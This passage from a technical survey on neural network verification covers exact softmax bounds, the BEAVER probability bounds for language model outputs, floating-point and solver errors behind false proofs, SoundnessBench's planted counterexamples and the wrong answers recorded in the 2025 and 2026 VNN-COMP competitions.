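| Standard transformer | 2 | 8 | 0.17 s | 14.7 s |
| Standard transformer | 3 | 8 | 1.05 s | 102 s |
| TinyBERT | 4 | 12 | 4.3 s | 281 s |
| Standard transformer | 6 | 8 | 11.4 s | 974 s |

On the six-layer models, the adjustable bounds certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier bounds did. The standard transformers had a hidden size of 512 and used a simplified form of normalisation. The property is also further from real attacks than it may appear because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the region around a word's embedding may contain few other meaningful words.

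Softmax is another source of error. It turns a token's attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which the layer uses to average values from all the tokens. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact minimum of this average when each score has a known range and the values are fixed. The average is smallest when the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. With K tokens sorted by value, there are only K + 1 ways to split them into these two groups, so the verifier can try them all.

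Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on models with a single attention block. For a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they certified 78% of correctly classified images at a per-pixel radius of 0.03, compared with 20% using CROWN. The gains were much smaller on harder tasks. For a model with 71% ordinary accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at a radius of 0.02. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose from 0.4% to 2.6% at a radius of 0.01.

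Branch-and-bound did not do better than the exact softmax bound on the small attention models where both were tested. With a limit of 600 seconds per problem, branch-and-bound averaged 268 to 395 seconds. In one setting it certified 50% of problems, while the exact softmax bound certified 62.5% in less than a tenth of a second each. α,β-CROWN had similar trouble with the small vision transformers in the 2026 competition.

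### Guarantees for language models

For large language models, researchers have mostly changed what they certify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that existing guarantees at this scale cover safety filters around the model, statistical properties of a set of prompts, or rules enforced while the model runs, but not the worst-case behaviour of the network itself.

For models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt passes a chosen test, such as containing no private information. This differs from certifying robustness because BEAVER does not consider changes to the prompt.

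BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, one token at a time. Running the model once on a partial response gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole response. BEAVER always explores the most likely unfinished response next. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.6 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.1. The remaining 0.3 belongs to responses it has not yet checked, so the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If the user requires at least 0.95, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky.

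The user can stop the search once every unexplored response has a probability below some tolerance, say 0.001. At any given length, fewer than 1,000 partial responses can be more likely than that, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. With a limit of 100 tokens, the search therefore needs at most 100,000 runs of the model. The bounds may still be wide then, because many unlikely responses can together account for much of the probability.

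Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. They measured computation mainly by the number of model runs, which doesn't depend on the hardware. With the same compute budget, BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier. They also applied BEAVER to random samples from a distribution of adversarial system prompts, which are instructions wrapped around a user's request to provoke bad behaviour. For every model and task, at least 42% of that distribution was risky, with 95% confidence.

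## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

Verifiers whose methods are sound on paper have certified networks with known counterexamples. Rounding errors and programming mistakes have each caused such false proofs. Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, but a proof depends on every bound the verifier computed.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The soundness theorems behind these methods assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. Most neural network software uses the 32-bit format, in which one operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the 64-bit format the limit is about 10⁻¹⁶. Because of rounding, the result can also depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001,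 but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Different processors order long sums differently, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different processors.

The toy network's exact robust radius is 1.25. At a radius of 1.25000001, the largest output is 2.50000002, so the property that y never exceeds 2.5 is false. But the 32-bit format has no number between 1.25 and about 1.2500001, so it stores the radius as 1.25. An exact verifier then finds a maximum of 2.5 and certifies the property.

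Rounding errors also accumulate. For a neuron with n inputs, the error in 32-bit arithmetic can reach about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the absolute values of the terms, or about 0.0002 of that sum for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Actual errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel. However, branch-and-bound closes a case as soon as its bound passes zero, and some bounds may pass zero by less than the rounding error.

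MILP solvers also add tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts constraints violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one. In the constraint v ≤ u·s, s should be 0 when a neuron is off, but the tolerance lets s reach 10⁻⁵. The neuron can then output up to u × 10⁻⁵, which is 0.00002 for u = 2 but 0.01 for u = 1,000. These tolerances enlarge the set of solutions, so by themselves they produce false counterexamples more readily than false proofs. Numerical error can cause a false proof if it makes the solver discard a branch that contains a real violation.

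Published studies have produced networks on which floating-point errors led some exact verifiers to give wrong answers.

### Planted counterexamples

The usual way to find such errors is to compare tools, but this fails when only one tool claims to have solved a problem. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that these proofs later turned out to be unsound. The 200 proofs ACT returned in 2026 were on the same benchmark.

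SoundnessBench avoids this problem by planting counterexamples in advance. Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random data with 10 to 75 input values. For ten inputs per network, they picked a point near the edge of the perturbation region and trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin while resisting attacks on the rest of the region. They then ran a strong attack on each region, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and dropped the planted counterexamples in regions where the attack succeeded. This left 206 of the original 260.

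The remaining counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy very small parts of the input region. In measurements on two networks, they were on average less than 0.001 away from an input that the network classifies correctly, in regions with radii of 0.2 and 0.5. Each network also comes with ten ordinary instances, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

A claimed proof on any of the 206 instances reveals a bug. The table shows where this happened when each instance had a 100-second limit.

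| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | convolutional with average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | convolutional with average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | convolutional with average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | convolutional with average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | convolutional with tanh | 10 of 18 |
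| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither could run the vision transformers. No tool gave a false proof on the 137 instances from ReLU networks without pooling or attention. That result is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a tool that runs out of time can't give a false proof.

The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, the library that computes linear bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image and averages the values inside it. If the window moved by anything other than its own width, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Anyone who had used NeuralSAT to check α,β-CROWN would have gotten the same false proof from both tools. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remains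 unknown, though its developers suspect a problem in how it used Gurobi's quadratic solver.

In November 2026, Deng and colleagues reported another error in auto_LiRPA, in its code for few-pixel attacks. The library certified some inputs for which they already had adversarial examples within the allowed number of pixels. They attribute this to the implementation and consider the underlying method sound. The code assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, whatever range the user gives, but many networks take rescaled inputs. One common scaling for handwritten digits changes the range to −0.42 to 2.82. The library's proof would then cover only part of the possible change to each pixel.

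### Wrong answers in the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. In 2025 they found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so it might break the property on one machine and narrowly fail to break it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one counting only counterexamples that break the property on the organisers' machine and the other allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the main track, with the 2026 counts for comparison.

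| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of one millionth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
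| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

SobolBox accounts for 88% of the wrong answers in 2025 when the tolerance applies. It runs the network on well-spread sample points, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and treats the range of outputs found as the full range, although the true range may be wider. On the toy network with inputs up to 1.4, if the search got only as far as x₁ = 1.2, SobolBox would put the maximum at 2.4 and report that the property holds, although y can reach 2.8. SobolBox's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

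Scoring with the tolerance counted 382 more of SobolBox's answers as wrong, all on the sentence classifiers. SobolBox had reported that 816 of the classifiers' 1,080 properties hold. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and found that only 433 hold. If α,β-CROWN was right, at least 383 of SobolBox's answers were wrong. Scoring without a tolerance identified only 21 of them.

The increases for NeuralSAT and CORA came entirely from a competition version of SoundnessBench in which every instance has a counterexample. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs there and CORA reported 18. Without the tolerance, all 30 earned points as correct. The tolerance may also cause some correct proofs to be counted as wrong, since a property can hold even if some input comes within a millionth of breaking it. PyRAT's two wrong answers, which appear only with the tolerance, could be such cases.

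NNV made all 19 of its errors on the CIFAR-100 networks. It reported that 190 of the 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 100. NNV's probabilistic conformal mode is a likely explanation.

### The stricter check of 2026

A tolerance can make two contradictory answers both correct. At a radius of 1.25, the toy property holds. If the checker lets inputs exceed the region by 0.0001, however, x₁ = 1.2501 becomes a valid counterexample, with an output of 2.5002. Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule that prevents this. The input must now lie inside the original region, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks, and treat the result in one of three ways:

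- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can refute another tool's proof.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't refute a proof.
- Otherwise the answer counts as wrong.

Two tools can therefore still earn full points for opposite answers to a borderline problem. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so the rule makes decisions reproducible but doesn't guarantee that they are correct for the network in exact real arithmetic.

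The 2026 total is higher mainly because of Agate, whose bug made its counterexamples invalid. The counts don't separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs. Of the 180 wrong answers from other verifiers, NeuralSAT and nnenum gave 140 on the sentence classifiers. NeuralSAT had no wrong answers on that benchmark in 2025, and the two competition reports list the same version of its code. The stricter check therefore probably explains much of NeuralSAT's increase.

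SobolBox's count of wrong answers fell to 2, but it still relied on sampling to report that 204 properties hold. A low count shows only that other tools found few valid counterexamples. Seven of ACT's ten wrong answers were on a benchmark of distorted digits in which only eight properties are false, which is another reason to be cautious about ACT's vision transformer proofs.

In the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties without a penalty, so this version evidently includes some that are true. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer that year.

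### Remedies and what they cost

Outward rounding accounts for the verifier's rounding error by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes them slightly wider but keeps them valid for real numbers. DeepPoly accounts for rounding in a similar way, and PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. Outward rounding is harder on a GPU, where standard matrix routines round to the nearest representable number and the verifier doesn't control the order of addition. A GPU verifier can instead widen each bound by a worst-case error term.

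Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, which α,β-CROWN supports, makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but it doubles the memory needed and is much slower on many GPUs. A precaution that takes less computation is to accept a proof only if the bound is above zero by a small margin, but this margin has to exceed the actual numerical error.

A checkable proof can catch a programming mistake, which none of these measures can do. The verifier records how it split the problem and why each case is safe, and a separate program checks the record. For the toy network, the checker would confirm that the cases a ≤ 0, "a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0" and "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" cover every input, and that y is at most 2 in each. The checker needs no search or splitting rule, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, and it can use exact fractions.

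A verifier's proof record may be very large because every closed case needs its own justification. The checker also has to parse the network and the property correctly, or it will confirm a proof about a different network or property.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that proof-producing verifiers work only with particular base verifiers, so they can't check the answers of most other tools. Kaulen and colleagues cite *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, as part of a growing area of research. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require a proof for every property a tool reports as true.

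For now, the most practical check is to run a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's bound library. SuperSimple, for example, can't independently check α,β-CROWN because both use auto_LiRPA. The second run may double the computation, and it gives no information if it times out.

Users can also test a verifier on their own network at a radius where an attack has succeeded. If the verifier certifies the network as robust there, it has a bug. This test takes little effort and would have exposed the few-pixel error in auto_LiRPA.

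### When the deployed network differs

Even a correct proof covers only the network that the verifier analysed. Engineers often change a network's arithmetic when they deploy it, for example by merging layers, switching to 16-bit numbers or rounding the weights to 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. Rounding this coarsely can change the outputs far more than ordinary floating-point error does.

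The original network's certificate still applies after conversion if there is a small enough proven bound on how much the class scores change. For example, if the conversion moves each score by at most 0.05 anywhere in the perturbation region, a certified margin above 0.1 is enough. Measuring the change on test images doesn't establish this bound, because the largest change may occur at an untested input. The alternative is to verify the converted network directly with a tool that models its rounding.

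### How exposed each method is

MILP verifiers usually work in 64-bit arithmetic, so their rounding errors are small. But their answers also depend on the solver's tolerances and on its code, which is large and, in Gurobi's case, closed to outsiders. Deng and colleagues explicitly assume a sound MILP solver in their soundness theorem for FocusBranch. Tight neuron limits make the answer more reliable as well as faster to compute, because they keep the constants in the encoding small.

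GPU branch-and-bound tools are more vulnerable to rounding errors because they often use 32-bit numbers and may close hundreds of thousands of cases for one property. A single case closed by mistake can invalidate the whole proof. The tools also support many kinds of layers and operations, which makes errors like the one in average pooling more likely.

IBP is the easiest of the three to make reliable. It needs only a few matrix operations per layer and no search, so outward rounding adds little work and a second programmer can reimplement it quickly. A verifier with simple bounds can still have errors elsewhere in the program, though. Agate used such bounds and still had by far the most wrong answers in 2026.
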